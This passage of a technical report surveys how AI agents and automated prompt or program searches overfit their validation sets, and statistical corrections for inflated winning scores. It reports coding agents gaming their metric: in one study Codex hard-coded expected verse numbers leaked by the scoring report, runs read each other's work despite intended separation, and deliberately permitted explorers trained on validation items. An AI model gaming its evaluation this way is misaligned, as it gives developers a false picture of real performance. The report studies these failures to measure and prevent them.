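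Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave the same language model 24 hours on MLE-bench tasks, either as independent sessions that each started from nothing or as one long session. The gap between the program with the best validation score and the one with the best test score was 6.8 percentile points for the independent sessions and 1.9 for the long session. They suggest the long session's gap was probably smaller because it reused the same validation pipeline for every attempt.

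In another experiment, three long sessions ran side by side on 14 tasks. The best program by test score improved from the 69th to the 72nd percentile, but the gap between it and the submitted program grew from 2.8 to 4.0 points, so the submission improved by only about one point. When the sessions could also send each other messages, the gap reached 9.7 points. Each session has its own validation pipeline, so scores are hard to compare across sessions, which could widen the gap. But separate sessions also produce more varied programs, which raises the best test score even if the validation noise stays the same. The confidence intervals were wide, and no one has yet separated the two effects.

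### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

AIRA2's agents reused a search split without visible harm. This might be typical if, as Arora and Zhang propose, good methods have short descriptions. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested the proposal directly in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They could do this because an AI agent, unlike a human researcher, can start over with no memory of what it has learned.

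Their experiment had three roles, all filled by the language model Claude Opus:

- An *explorer* edited a training script, trained a model for up to 5 or 10 minutes on the tasks that used graphics processors, and asked for its score on a validation set it could not read. It did this up to several hundred times.
- A *compressor* read the record of the search and described the strategy behind each new best model in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
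- A *reproducer* received only that description and the training data, and had to build the model again.

Bertran and colleagues ran this on eight datasets, including census records, photographs, film reviews and text for training a small language model. The validation sets held between 5,000 and 50,000 items, or five million tokens for the language model. Reproducers given a 32-token description matched the explorer on 38 of 41 new-best models. The three failures were on two image benchmarks, where the description left out details that mattered. Reproducers given an empty description only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the 32 tokens carried useful information. In the language-model task, the explorer had changed about 30 settings, yet 16 tokens were enough to recover its performance. With 8 tokens, the description no longer covered the batch size and two other settings, and performance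 collapsed.

This is good evidence that the strategies were simple, but it can miss small amounts of overfitting. A reproducer counted as a match if its score was at most 5% worse in relative terms, so at an accuracy of 94% it could fall more than four points short. The test would therefore miss an inflation of two points, which would matter to someone choosing between prompts. A separate set of held-out items gives better evidence here, and on all eight datasets the explorer's validation and held-out scores stayed close throughout the search.

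The theoretical guarantee for 32 tokens is also weak. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are so many possible descriptions that the margin of error on 5,000 items is about 19 points. Bertran and colleagues call this guarantee loose, because a compressor writing machine-learning shorthand uses only a small part of the vocabulary. The guarantee covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's original.

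### One bit of feedback

To get a guarantee for the explorer itself, Bertran and colleagues used a version of the Ladder that told it only whether each model had beaten the best one so far. On all eight datasets, explorers with this one bit of feedback did as well on held-out items as explorers with full scores, or slightly better. The team attributes this to the explorer mostly choosing between quite different strategies, with differences large enough for a yes or no to reveal.

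The guarantee comes from counting the possible replies. Once the training data and the explorer's random choices are fixed, only the replies determine what it does next. Suppose the search stops after 50 queries or seven improvements, whichever comes first. The first query always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. The model at the *j*-th improvement then depends only on where the other *j* − 1 improvements fell among the remaining 49 queries, and the number of ways this can happen is

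*N*<sub>*j*</sub> = the number of ways to choose *j* − 1 queries out of 49

The earlier margin formula then applies, with *N*<sub>*j*</sub> in place of *k* and the 5% chance of failure divided equally among the seven improvements. With 5,000 items, *N*<sub>1</sub> is 1 and the margin for the first model is 2.4 points. For the seventh model, *N*<sub>7</sub> is about 14 million and the margin is 4.7 points. All seven margins hold at once with 95% probability. If the explorer received exact scores, the earlier counting argument would give a margin of about 21 points for the same 50 queries.

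For accuracies far from 50%, a sharper inequality reduces the margins further. On the five classification datasets, the margins were between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the measured gaps between validation and held-out scores were at most 1.9 points. The margins were small enough to show that the best models were better than the early ones, and not only on the validation set. The developer has to fix the two limits before the search starts, because choosing them after seeing the results would invalidate the count.

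This guarantee is weak for small selection sets. On 300 questions, the same limits give a margin of 10 points for the first model and 19 for the seventh.

### Agents that can read the validation items

In those experiments, the explorer could not access the validation items. Bertran and colleagues also ran a version designed to fail. They told the explorer to maximize validation accuracy by any means and let it read the validation data. On several tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels that would reward memorization. Of 102 new-best models, 38 had a validation result more than 10% better than their held-out result. The explorers often trained on validation items or mixed them into the training data.

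Reproducers with 128-token descriptions could not match these scores. The team tested whether a failed reproduction could identify overfitting, and the test flagged all 38 overfitted models and only 6 of the other 64. The explorers had used the actual answers, which is closer to leakage than to selection bias, so this result does not show that the test would catch a slow build-up of lucky scores. It would still be easy to run on a suspicious result because it needs no new data.

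Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, observed the same behavior without asking for it. For an app that helps people memorize the Quran, they wanted a program that could identify the verses in a noisy automatic transcript of a recitation and split the text between them. They gave the task to two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with three runs each and a limit of 30 experiments or one hour. The agents kept any change that lowered an error score on 258 recordings. The score added up the errors in identifying verses, splitting the text and rejecting recordings that were not recitations, and an empty program scored 2.0.

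Codex reached an average error of 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. But the scoring report listed the expected verse numbers for every mistake, and Codex wrote many of them into its programs. Codex's final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One of Codex's programs had an entry that mapped a single garbled transcript to its answer. When Claude Code stopped, after 12 or 13 experiments, Codex was only modestly ahead, and it gained most of its final lead in later experiments.

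The team then repeated the study with a frozen split of 151 recordings for the agents and 107 for a final test. They also removed the expected answers from the report and told both agents about the held-out recordings. They isolated each run from the others because one Codex run had read a Claude run's unfinished program through a shared code repository, and Claude runs had twice saved notes for future runs. The team discarded the affected runs of this second study and repeated them.

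| Average error | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, on the recordings the agents optimized | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, on the recordings the agents optimized | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Second study, held-out, without the rejection errors | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex did not hard-code any verse numbers this time. Its scores were still much too good on the recordings it tuned on, but it identified and split verses in new recordings better than Claude Code did. The extra tuning seems to have been wasted but not harmful. Codex's overall result was worse because one run failed to reject a recording that was not a recitation. Only two of the 107 held-out recordings were not recitations, so this single mistake added 0.5 to that run's error.

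The second study changed four things together, so it can't show whether the split, the missing answers, the warning or the isolation ended the memorization. Askarbekuly and colleagues say the most valuable follow-up would vary only the warning. They also acknowledge that they chose the program for their app by its held-out score, so its error of 0.079 on the held-out recordings is slightly optimistic.

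### Tuning on six models

The most severe overfitting came from a search with only 34 candidates. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) study agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Running a full benchmark of these agents is slow and expensive, so they wanted a small subset of tasks that would predict a new model's score on the whole set. In one experiment, they asked a coding agent to invent a method for finding such a subset.

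The agent received the results of six models on 107 tasks. Each of its methods had to pick 32 tasks and predict a model's full score from them. To score a method, the system fitted it to five of the models and measured the error on the sixth, leaving out each model in turn. The agent saw this validation error and revised its method. The researchers withheld a seventh model's results from the agent.

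Over the 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One model is too few to tell whether the methods got slightly worse, but the drop in validation error brought no improvement on that model.

The method had to work for a new model, so the independent units were the six models, not the 107 tasks. The agent could choose among about 10<sup>27</sup> sets of 32 tasks and could also change the formula that turned the 32 results into a prediction, yet it had to match only two numbers for each model. Leaving one model out did not keep selection bias out of the validation error, because the agent kept revising its methods in response to all six results.

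The same difficulty affects the method the team adopted, which they also picked after several rounds of leaving one model out. On another benchmark, OSWorld, the method selects 50 tasks, and the error on left-out models is 2.2 points, compared with 4.4 for 49 tasks and 4.2 for 51. The rule that set the size used rankings, not this error, but the 2.2 is still partly luck because the error roughly doubles when one task is added or removed. The error for a new model is probably nearer to 4 points.

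### Independent units, feedback and access

| Experiment | Units in the selection set | What the agent learned | Validation answers within reach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hambardzumyan and colleagues, fixed split | 10% of each competition's labeled data | Scores | No | No sign of overfitting |
| Bertran and colleagues, normal search | At least 5,000 items | Scores, or one bit per query | No | Gaps stayed small |
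| Bertran and colleagues, designed to fail | Smaller on several tasks | Everything | Yes | 38 of 102 models overfitted |
| Askarbekuly and colleagues, first study | 258 recordings | Scores and expected answers | Yes | 19 to 41 verse numbers in each Codex program |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | 6 models | Exact errors | Yes | Validation error near zero, no gain on a seventh model |

Feedback is the only factor that has been tested on its own. Bertran and colleagues changed it from full scores to one bit, kept everything else the same and found no loss. On sets of 5,000 items or more, then, the agents had made little use of exact scores, whether helpful or harmful. The number of units and access to the items changed together with other things, so their separate effects are harder to judge. Hu and Tang's prompt loops do allow a comparison for the number of units, and there the inflation shrank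 steadily as the selection set grew from 16 items to 256.

The coding agents optimized the program on 151 recordings from only nine learners, and the team split the data by recording, not by learner. The held-out scores therefore measure how well the program does on new recordings from similar users. They are weaker evidence of how it will do for a new learner with a different accent or microphone. Similarly, one of the Kaggle outliers had about 4,000 test recordings from seven people.

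Restricting the feedback does not help when there are very few units. If the agent that searched for task subsets had received one bit per query, with the same limit of seven improvements, the margin would have been 69 points on a 100-point scale for the first model and more than 100 for the seventh. Even if Aggarwal and colleagues had also hidden the six models' results from the agent, they would still have needed more models to tell a good method from a lucky one.

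## Experiments comparing reused, fresh and mixed item sets

Hu and Tang compared reused and redrawn selection sets in one setting, with three runs of each. Other researchers have varied which items each candidate runs on, how many items it runs on, or how often the program rescores the incumbent. Most of them wanted to save runs, so they seldom measured inflation, but their results show how the choice of items affects what a search finds.

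### Re-scoring recorded searches with fewer items

Luo and colleagues recorded 24 searches for better agent programs, across four benchmarks, two search frameworks (ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve) and three seeds. Each search made 80 proposals and ran every working program on all 300 selection tasks. They then re-scored the recorded searches as if only the first ten candidates had run on all 300 tasks and each later one on 60. They tried several ways of choosing the 60 tasks and compared the results with the scores from all 300.

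| Tasks for each later candidate | Score used | Close pairs in the right order | Archive regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same informative tasks for all | Predicted full score | 73.2% | 0.43 points |
| The same informative tasks for all | Plain average | 69.8% | 1.02 points |
| Different informative tasks | Predicted full score | 67.4% | 0.56 points |
| The same random tasks for all | Predicted full score | 64.9% | 0.71 points |
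| Different random tasks | Predicted full score | 62.6% | 0.78 points |

A close pair is two candidates whose full scores differ by at most 3 points. Guessing would put half of these pairs in the right order. The archive is the set of candidates the search picks parents from. Archive regret is the gap in average full score between the ten best candidates so far and the ten that the reduced-evaluation scheme ranks highest.

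Sharing tasks raised close-pair accuracy by 2.3 points for random tasks and by 5.8 points for informative ones, which some candidates solve and others fail. The gain was larger for informative tasks even though the "different" informative sets already overlapped by about half. A paired comparison has little noise to remove on a task that nearly every candidate solves.

The plain average ranked candidates about as well overall as the predicted score, but its archive regret was more than twice as large. It put the first ten candidates, which had run on all 300 tasks, on a different scale from the later ones.

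These figures measure agreement with the full selection set, not with the candidates' true performance. If two candidates disagree on 16.8% of tasks, as in the earlier example, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.4 points on 300 tasks. Many close pairs are therefore in the wrong order by chance in the full scores, and a scheme that reproduced those scores perfectly would reproduce the errors.

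### New searches with a shared core

Re-scoring can't show how a scheme would have changed later proposals, so Luo and colleagues also ran new searches. Their full method, EvalAlloc, described earlier, uses a shared core of 54 tasks, six tasks chosen for each candidate, and a final knockout.

EvalAlloc chooses the core by estimating *p*(1 − *p*) for each task, where *p* is the chance that a candidate solves it, and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. After ten candidates, a task that five of them solved gets a value of 0.73, and a task that all ten solved gets −0.16. From the second round of the knockout, EvalAlloc also adjusts each candidate's average for the difficulty of the tasks it ran on.

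The table gives the winners' average scores on separate test sets of about 300 tasks per benchmark. Cost is the number of runs as a percentage of the number needed to run all proposals on all 300 selection tasks. Full scoring can use less than 100% because programs that fail to load use no runs.

| Scheme | ShinkaEvolve: test score / cost | AdaEvolve: test score / cost |
|---|---|---|
| No scores at all, last program returned | 50.4 / 0% | 59.1 / 0% |
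| No scores during the search, knockout at the end | 67.8 / 22% | 64.0 / 23% |
| A random half of the tasks for each candidate | 69.1 / 42% | 68.9 / 49% |
| 20% of the tasks, then all of them for promising candidates | 69.5 / 47% | 70.1 / 56% |
| All 300 tasks | 69.7 / 84% | 70.9 / 99% |
| EvalAlloc | 70.8 / 44% | 72.3 / 46% |

EvalAlloc used about half as many runs as full scoring and had a higher average in all eight combinations of benchmark and framework. Its lead ranged from 0.1 to 2.8 points, but each combination had only three seeds, and the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 9.0 points. It is safer to conclude that halving the runs did no visible harm than that it improved the programs.

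The core is heavily reused, since about 70 candidates run on the same 54 tasks. Scores on the selection set can't show whether this reuse inflated the results, because the knockout also uses those tasks. On the test set, the winners were no worse than those from full scoring. The test results don't show how much the winners' selection scores were inflated, and no scheme in the table used fresh items.

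The team also tested the method on ShinkaEvolve with one part removed at a time. Replacing the informative shared tasks with random shared ones lowered the average test score by 2.9 points. Dropping the final knockout lowered it by 1.7, and dropping the model that predicts full scores lowered it by 1.2. With random shared tasks, the method scored 67.9, below the 69.1 of the scheme that gave each candidate its own random half of the tasks. That scheme used more tasks per candidate during the search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing items, but sharing was not enough by itself.

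The searches without scores can't adapt to the selection set, so they serve as a reference point. On ShinkaEvolve, a knockout among their candidates came within 2 points of full scoring with about a quarter of the runs. On AdaEvolve it fell 7 points short, so there the benefit of feedback far outweighed the risk of overfitting to it.

### Tournaments on newly drawn items

In each search round of *RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026), three agents run on the same 20 items, which are drawn at random from the training data rather than taken from a fixed selection set. Each pair of agents counts as a match, and the program updates their Elo ratings. Elo is a rating system from chess in which beating a stronger opponent earns more points. The winner stays for the next round, against a newly written agent and one of the two highest-rated others.

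The program may pick an item more than once, so not all draws are fresh. About 21 rounds of 20 items make about 420 draws. Only about 13 of these would be repeats if the program drew from the 6,601 training questions of a database benchmark, compared with about 160 if it drew from the 400 puzzles of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

The system also replays items on purpose. The model that writes the new agent first sees the results of the latest round. The program then runs the new agent on the 20 items from the round before that, where the older agents already have results, and the model may revise the agent before it enters the tournament. Like irace with its elites, the system saves evaluations by reusing earlier results. But here the replayed items only guide a revision, so an incumbent that was lucky on them gains no advantage in the next match.

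Borthwick and colleagues compared their system with GEPA and with Autoresearch, a method in which one long session keeps or discards each edit based on its score on a fixed validation set. Every search had a budget of 1,500 evaluations, each consisting of one run of an agent on one item. The table shows test scores from two experiments, one that removed the replay step and one that halved the validation sets of GEPA and Autoresearch.

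| Benchmark | RoboPhD without / with the replay step | GEPA with 200 / 100 validation items | Autoresearch with 200 / 100 validation items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 63.7% / 65.8% | 57.5% / 58.5% | 50.2% / 54.2% |
| Text2SQL (database queries) | 62.6% / 64.5% | 57.2% / 60.4% | 51.6% / 60.7% |
| DocFinQA (questions on financial filings) | 41.2% / 50.4% | 37.9% / 40.0% | 45.9% / 48.2% |
| Can't Be Late (cloud costs, lower is better) | $93.8 / $90.7 | $92.5 / $89.3 | $89.5 / $87.6 |

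The replay step helped on all four benchmarks, but only the gain on DocFinQA is large. A score of 65% on ARC-AGI's 400 test puzzles has a standard error of 2.4 points, so a gain of 2.1 points could be luck, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated searches. The experiment also compares doing both replay and revision with doing neither, so running the new agent on 20 fresh items and then revising it might have helped as much.

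The smaller validation set did better in all eight comparisons. If the size made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen once in 256 times. With 100 items instead of 200, GEPA could validate about 13 candidates instead of 7. Hu and Tang's GEPA runs fit this result, since those with a small set found prompts about as good as those with a large set for the same number of answers.

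Borthwick and colleagues infer that under a tight budget the best size for a validation set tends towards zero, but two sizes are weak evidence for this. Their system also still uses items to select agents, since results on 20 new items determine which agent is kept in each round. It beat GEPA and Autoresearch on three of the four benchmarks, but it differs from them in too many ways to attribute this to the choice of items. For example, GEPA's proposing model had no tools for running code.

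The Elo ratings are also a weak way to combine rounds. Borthwick and colleagues simulated three agents with true accuracies of 70%, 69% and 68%. After 30 rounds of 20 items, the ratings put the best agent first 47% of the time, versus 33% for a random guess. A plain average over the 600 items would do better, at about 56% by my estimate using normal distributions, because the ratings ignore the size of each win.

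Agents that join in different rounds run on different items, so their plain averages are not directly comparable. The ratings avoid this problem.

### Scoring the incumbent again

A program can also keep its items and repeat the runs. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) let a language model edit the harness of a travel-planning agent. They used 48 tasks for every decision and kept 72 others for the final evaluation. Each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was the average of four runs over the 48 tasks. Every round tested two edits. After accepting one, the program ran the new harness four more times on the same tasks, and later edits had to beat this second score.

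In three rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model, the accepted edits first scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323, and the same harnesses scored 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 on the new runs. Tian and colleagues attribute the drops to the winner's curse. The drops average 0.030, but by their own bound, choosing the better of two such scores should add at most 0.014 on average. They picked the three rounds as illustrations, so the drops are probably larger than usual. In their search with a 9-billion-parameter model, the three accepted edits scored 0.380, 0.379 and 0.374 at first and 0.377, 0.366 and 0.390 on the new runs, so the average did not change.

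The team adopted this rule after an earlier search stalled. One lucky score had set the standard too high, and the program then rejected eight candidates in a row. New runs fix this problem, called lock-in, when the luck came from random variation between runs. In the 4-billion-parameter search, the fix took 1,920 runs on top of the 4,992 that scored the candidates.

Rerunning the same 48 tasks can't remove the luck of having drawn them. Tian and colleagues say their bound covers only measurement noise, and they rely on 72 held-out tasks to account for the choice of tasks. On the held-out tasks, the smaller model's harness gained 0.133, compared with 0.143 on the selection tasks, and the larger model's gained 0.119, compared with 0.056. Neither search shows overfitting to the selection tasks, but the searches tested only 26 and 10 edits. The team also scored some held-out runs on a different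 night, which can shift a score by up to 0.05.

### Reshuffled splits in hyperparameter tuning

Developers tuning hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, usually split their labeled data once and score every configuration on the same validation set. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, tested drawing a new random split for each configuration. Configurations were then no longer compared on the same examples, but this approach often led to better models.

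Their theory explains when this can happen. With a fixed split, an unlucky draw of items can make every configuration near the best one look bad at once. With new splits, each of those configurations is scored on a different draw, so one of them is likely to do well, although a bad configuration can also do well by chance.

Suppose a search compares two groups of ten near-identical configurations, and the true scores in one group are 2 points lower than in the other. Each measured score comes from 200 items and has a standard error of 3.2 points.

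- If each configuration has its own items, the top score belongs to the worse group about 23% of the time.
- If all of them share the same items and the two groups' errors are unrelated, this happens about 33% of the time. Ten near-copies on the same items amount to a single measurement.
- If they share items and the two groups' errors have a correlation of 0.9, it happens only about 8% of the time.

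Sharing items is therefore better for telling closely related candidates apart, while separate items can be better for choosing between families of candidates that fail on different items. Nagler and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Reshuffling helped when the configurations near the best one were about equally good and the noise was not strongly correlated between configurations, and it did harm otherwise.

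They then tuned four kinds of model on tables of 500 to 5,000 rows, with 500 random configurations per search, and tested the winning configurations on 5,000 other rows. Reshuffling a single 80/20 split improved the winners substantially, often to the level of five-fold cross-validation, which trains five times as many models. Reshuffling the cross-validation folds made little difference, because every configuration is scored on all the rows either way. When the search optimized log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, reshuffling usually made results worse on small samples.

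Later work has been less favorable to reshuffling. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, tuned image classifiers on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, using 100 to 3,000 images and 50 configurations per search. The study scored classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In 11 of 12 conditions, the winning configuration's validation score was further from its test score with reshuffled splits than with a fixed split, and the difference was statistically clear in six. With 300 X-rays, the gap was 0.049 larger with reshuffling. The winners' test scores were generally similar under both methods.

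The winner's curse predicts a larger gap when each configuration has its own split, because the scores do not share the same random error. The same applies to the AI research agents that chose their own splits. Reshuffling can therefore find an equally good or better configuration and still give a worse estimate of its performance.

Buturović's results don't explain why the improvement in the models themselves did not appear. The searches tested a tenth as many configurations as those of Nagler and colleagues, so they had less opportunity to overfit a fixed split. All the classifiers also started from networks trained on the same photographs, so their errors may have been strongly correlated. Neither explanation has been tested yet.

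Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often a fixed split misleads a search. They define overtuning as the amount by which the final incumbent's true performance is worse than that of the best earlier incumbent. They re-analyzed seven collections of tuning runs, leaving out runs in which tuning had barely improved anything. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, and about 10% lost all the improvement they had made. A score can be heavily inflated without overtuning if the search still picks the right configuration.

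They also describe a 2018 study by Lévesque on 118 datasets, in which reshuffling helped, particularly with a single split. Setting aside extra data for the final choice made the results worse in that study because it left less data for training. Prompt searches don't have this problem in the same form, since nobody trains a model on the items, but each extra item still has to be run.

None of these tuning experiments uses fresh items. A reshuffled split draws on the same labeled data every time, so a long search can still adapt to the data as a whole.

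Tests of irace don't settle the question either, because every version that Ye and colleagues compared replayed old instances in the same way. Besides the two problems described earlier, they tuned a solver for logical formulas, where picking parents partly at random made little difference on most instances.

### Shared items, small sets and untested mixtures

The studies agree most clearly that scoring closely related candidates, such as successive rewrites of one prompt, on the same items ranks them better. This supports running all candidates in a round on one set, but it doesn't support reusing that set in the next round. The reshuffling results don't contradict this finding because they concern searches over very different configurations.

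Unlike a paired comparison on fresh items, reuse allows informative items to be chosen from earlier results. EvalAlloc uses results from ten earlier candidates to identify informative tasks, and choosing such tasks raised close-pair accuracy by 8.3 points over shared random ones. Fresh items cannot be chosen this way without first running other programs on them. Mixing informative old items with fresh ones might keep much of this advantage while limiting carried-over luck.

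Researchers also agree that a search with a fixed budget can score most candidates on few items if it then scores the best ones on more. The limits of this approach are less clear. In Hu and Tang's experiments, MIPROv2, which writes all its instructions at the start, found better prompts with 256 items than with 16.

None of these studies varies the replayed share while holding everything else fixed. Hu and Tang compared 100% with 0%. EvalAlloc's core makes up 90% of each later candidate's tasks, but the other 10% come from the same 300 tasks, and Luo and colleagues did not vary the size of the core. In RoboPhD, each new agent runs on 20 replayed items and then 20 newly drawn ones, but the replayed items do not count in choosing the winner. None of these experiments tested shares of 25%, 50% or 75%, or a schedule that starts with fresh items and replays more of them later.

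Such an experiment could test the earlier formula for carried-over luck, which predicts twice as much final inflation with 75% replay as with 50%. Measuring the effect on real gains would take many more runs than the existing studies used. Hu and Tang's comparison of 16 and 256 selection items on GSM8K had a standard error of 2.2 points with eight seeds, so reducing it to 1 point would take about 39 seeds for each replay share.

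## Statistical corrections for a selected score

Many developers have a few hundred items and can't get more. Thresholdout and the Ladder make those items last longer by hiding results while the search runs. The corrections below instead either divide the items so that some stay independent of the choice, or estimate how much of a winning score is luck. Most come from fields such as genomics and finance, which faced the problem long before prompt search existed.

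### Nested cross-validation

Five-fold cross-validation gives a fair estimate for one method fixed in advance. If a developer tries many settings and reports the best cross-validated score, that score tends to be too high because of the winner's curse, as with any score selected for being the best.

Varma and Simon measured the effect in *Bias in Error Estimation When Using Cross-Validation for Model Selection* (2006). They generated artificial gene-expression data in which the two classes did not differ, so every classifier would be wrong half the time on new samples. After tuning, one type of classifier had a cross-validation error below 30% on 18.5% of the data sets, and another type did so on 38%. Nested cross-validation removed most of this bias. It works as follows:

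1. Split the items into five folds and set one aside.
2. Run the entire search on the other four, including every comparison that leads to a winner.
3. Score that winner once on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat with each fold in turn and average the five scores.

Nested cross-validation reruns the whole search inside each fold and scores each held-out item with the winner of a search that never used it. This also removes adaptive overfitting, however many rounds the search takes.

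The result describes the search procedure rather than any one prompt. The five searches usually return five different prompts, and the developer deploys a sixth, found by a final search on all the items. The estimate may be slightly low for that prompt, because each of the five searches had only 80% of the items. The method also adds many runs. In this report's first example, with 20 prompts, 100 questions and 10 rounds, the search on all the items takes 20,000 runs and the five nested searches add 80,000.

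Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found that selection bias is often as large as the differences between the learning algorithms researchers want to compare. They also warn against the common shortcut of choosing settings once on part of the data and reusing them in every later split, because the items that guided the choice then reappear as test items.

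### Splitting after the search: SIREN

Zhang and colleagues, who distinguished the retrospective question from the operational one, wanted an estimate that doesn't require rerunning the search. The ideal answer to the operational question is the whole procedure's average score over the draw of development items, the random choices of the search and the new items. Their method, SIREN, approaches this figure from a single finished search:

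1. Freeze a shortlist of candidates when the search ends. The team kept 10 from a random search and 6 from DSPy, a framework that includes the MIPROv2 optimizer.
2. Run every finalist on a separate pool of items that the search has not used.
3. Split the pool at random into two halves. Scores on the first half give each finalist a weight, and the second half supplies the scores that these weights average.
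4. Do this for 10 random splits and average the results.
5. Estimate the uncertainty with 2,000 bootstrap draws. Each draw multiplies every item's contribution to the estimate by a random number and records how far the total moves.

An item's contribution includes its effect on both the weights and the reported score, so the interval accounts for uncertainty in the choice.

In simulations, Zhang and colleagues gave a system several equally good candidates, each scored on 500 items. Reporting the best score overstated the true score by 1.5 points with 3 candidates and by 4.0 with 50, while SIREN's average error stayed within 0.3 points. When a system with 50 candidates was compared with an equally good one with 3, ranking by best score put the larger search first 94% of the time. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around the best of 50 contained the true value in only 49% of trials and lay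 above it in the rest.

The weights handle near ties. If each split picks its top finalist and two finalists are close, the pick changes from split to split, and the bootstrap doesn't capture this variation. In the worst case, 95% intervals without the weights covered the true value 89.8% of the time. With smooth weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

Because of these weights, SIREN also estimates something different: the score of its weighted rule, not the winner's score. The real experiments covered 176 combinations of 11 open-weight models, the Math and Law questions of the benchmark MMLU-Pro, two search methods and four budgets. On average, the winner's plain score was 1.85 points above the reference value for the weighted rule, while SIREN's estimate was off by 0.24. Most of the 1.85-point gap comes from the rule rather than luck. At the setting used in the experiments, a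 finalist that scores 5 points higher than another gets only about 5% more weight, so the rule picks a finalist almost at random. In one case, the default prompt scored 32.5% and the search's winner 32.4%, while the weighted rule scored 21.3%.

A later analysis by the same team separates the two effects. It simulated new data by resampling the items and judged each method against the rule that method describes. The average error was 0.22 points for the winner's plain score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods correctly identified whether tuning had beaten the default in 165 of 176 cases. With more than 1,000 unused items and at most ten finalists, luck therefore added very little to the winner's score. A developer who plans to deploy the top finalist needs an estimate for that finalist, but SIREN at this setting estimates the score of a mixture.

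### Can the search's own items serve as held-out data?

Zhang and colleagues assume in their guarantee that the shortlist is fixed and that the evaluation items are independent of the search that produced it.

The earlier chain of light rewrites shows why splitting reused questions doesn't correct the score. After ten rounds on the same 100 questions, the incumbent answers more than 90 correctly, but its true accuracy is still 70%. If the developer splits those questions in half, the incumbent scores about 90% on each half. Averaging over 10 or 1,000 splits gives about the same result. Every question influenced the finalists, so neither half of any split is fresh data.

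Splitting used items removes the selection bias if the developer wrote all the candidates before scoring any of them. Each candidate is then independent of the items, so the only bias comes from picking the best. A split can therefore correct the selected score from a single round of 20 prompts. A search that adapts needs either new items or nested cross-validation that reruns the search from before the adaptation began.

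Zhang and colleagues compared their method, SIREN, with complete reruns in two small experiments on the Law questions. In five-fold nested cross-validation with 20 reruns, the returned prompts averaged 32.4% on the outer folds, and SIREN's estimates averaged 32.7%. In the other experiment, the weighted rule from one search scored 0.5 points below the average prompt from ten repeated searches, with a confidence interval from −3.0 to 1.9 points. That interval is too wide to establish equivalence within the 1-point margin they had set.

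### Shrinkage toward the group mean

Shrinkage uses the results of one round and needs no extra items. It pulls the winner's measured gain toward the average of its group, by an amount that depends on how noisy the scores are.

Hu and Tang estimate that amount from the item-by-item results. Suppose four rewrites have measured gains of 6, 2, 0 and −4 points over the incumbent. The gains have a mean of 1 and a variance of 17.3. Part of this variance is noise, which depends on how often the rewrites disagree. If two rewrites disagree on 16% of the items, the noise specific to each has a variance of about 0.08 / *n*, or 800 / *n* in squared points, where *n* is the number of items. Subtracting this from 17.3 gives an estimate of the variance of the true gains.

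| | 200 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the measured gains | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Variance due to noise | 4 | 16 |
| Estimated true variance | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| Share of the winner's lead that is real | 77% | 8% |
| Estimated gain of the winner | 1 + 0.77 × 5 = 4.8 points | 1 + 0.08 × 5 = 1.4 points |

The same measured gain of 6 points is mostly real on 200 items and mostly luck on 50.

The group average may be wrong, because the incumbent's luck affects all four measured gains. Correcting it requires outside information about how good rewrites usually are. If a pilot run shows that the average rewrite loses 5 points, Hu and Tang's formula also pulls the group average toward −5. In the example with 200 items, if the shared noise is as large as the individual noise, this lowers the average from 1 to −2.6 points and the winner's estimated gain from 4.8 to 1.2.

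Hu and Tang tested the first step on recorded searches, using only the results available at each round. With 16 selection items, the winners' measured lead over their group was 5.0 points too high on average, and after shrinkage it was within 0.6 points of the held-out value. But a single run's estimate of the share to keep was imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21. The normal distribution was also a rough fit because a few rewrites did catastrophic damage. These rewrites inflate the estimated variance and make the leads look more reliable than they are.

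Shrinking scores within a round does not remove the luck from earlier rounds, which is why the 64-item audit did much better than shrinkage on loops with 16 selection items.

### Inference on winners

Shrinkage needs an assumption about how ability varies across candidates. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) avoids this assumption by using the size of the winner's lead. The method was meant for problems such as judging the best of several policies in a randomized trial.

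The conditional method accounts for the fact that the winner must have scored above the runner-up. It estimates the winner's true accuracy as the value at which the observed score would be the median of all the scores that would have won. In an example with 20 prompts, each scored on 100 questions with a standard error of 4.6 points and independent errors, the winner scores 79%.

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate for the winner |
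|---|---|
| 71% | 78.7% |
| 75% | 77.1% |
| 77% | 73.0% |
| 78% | 65.2% |

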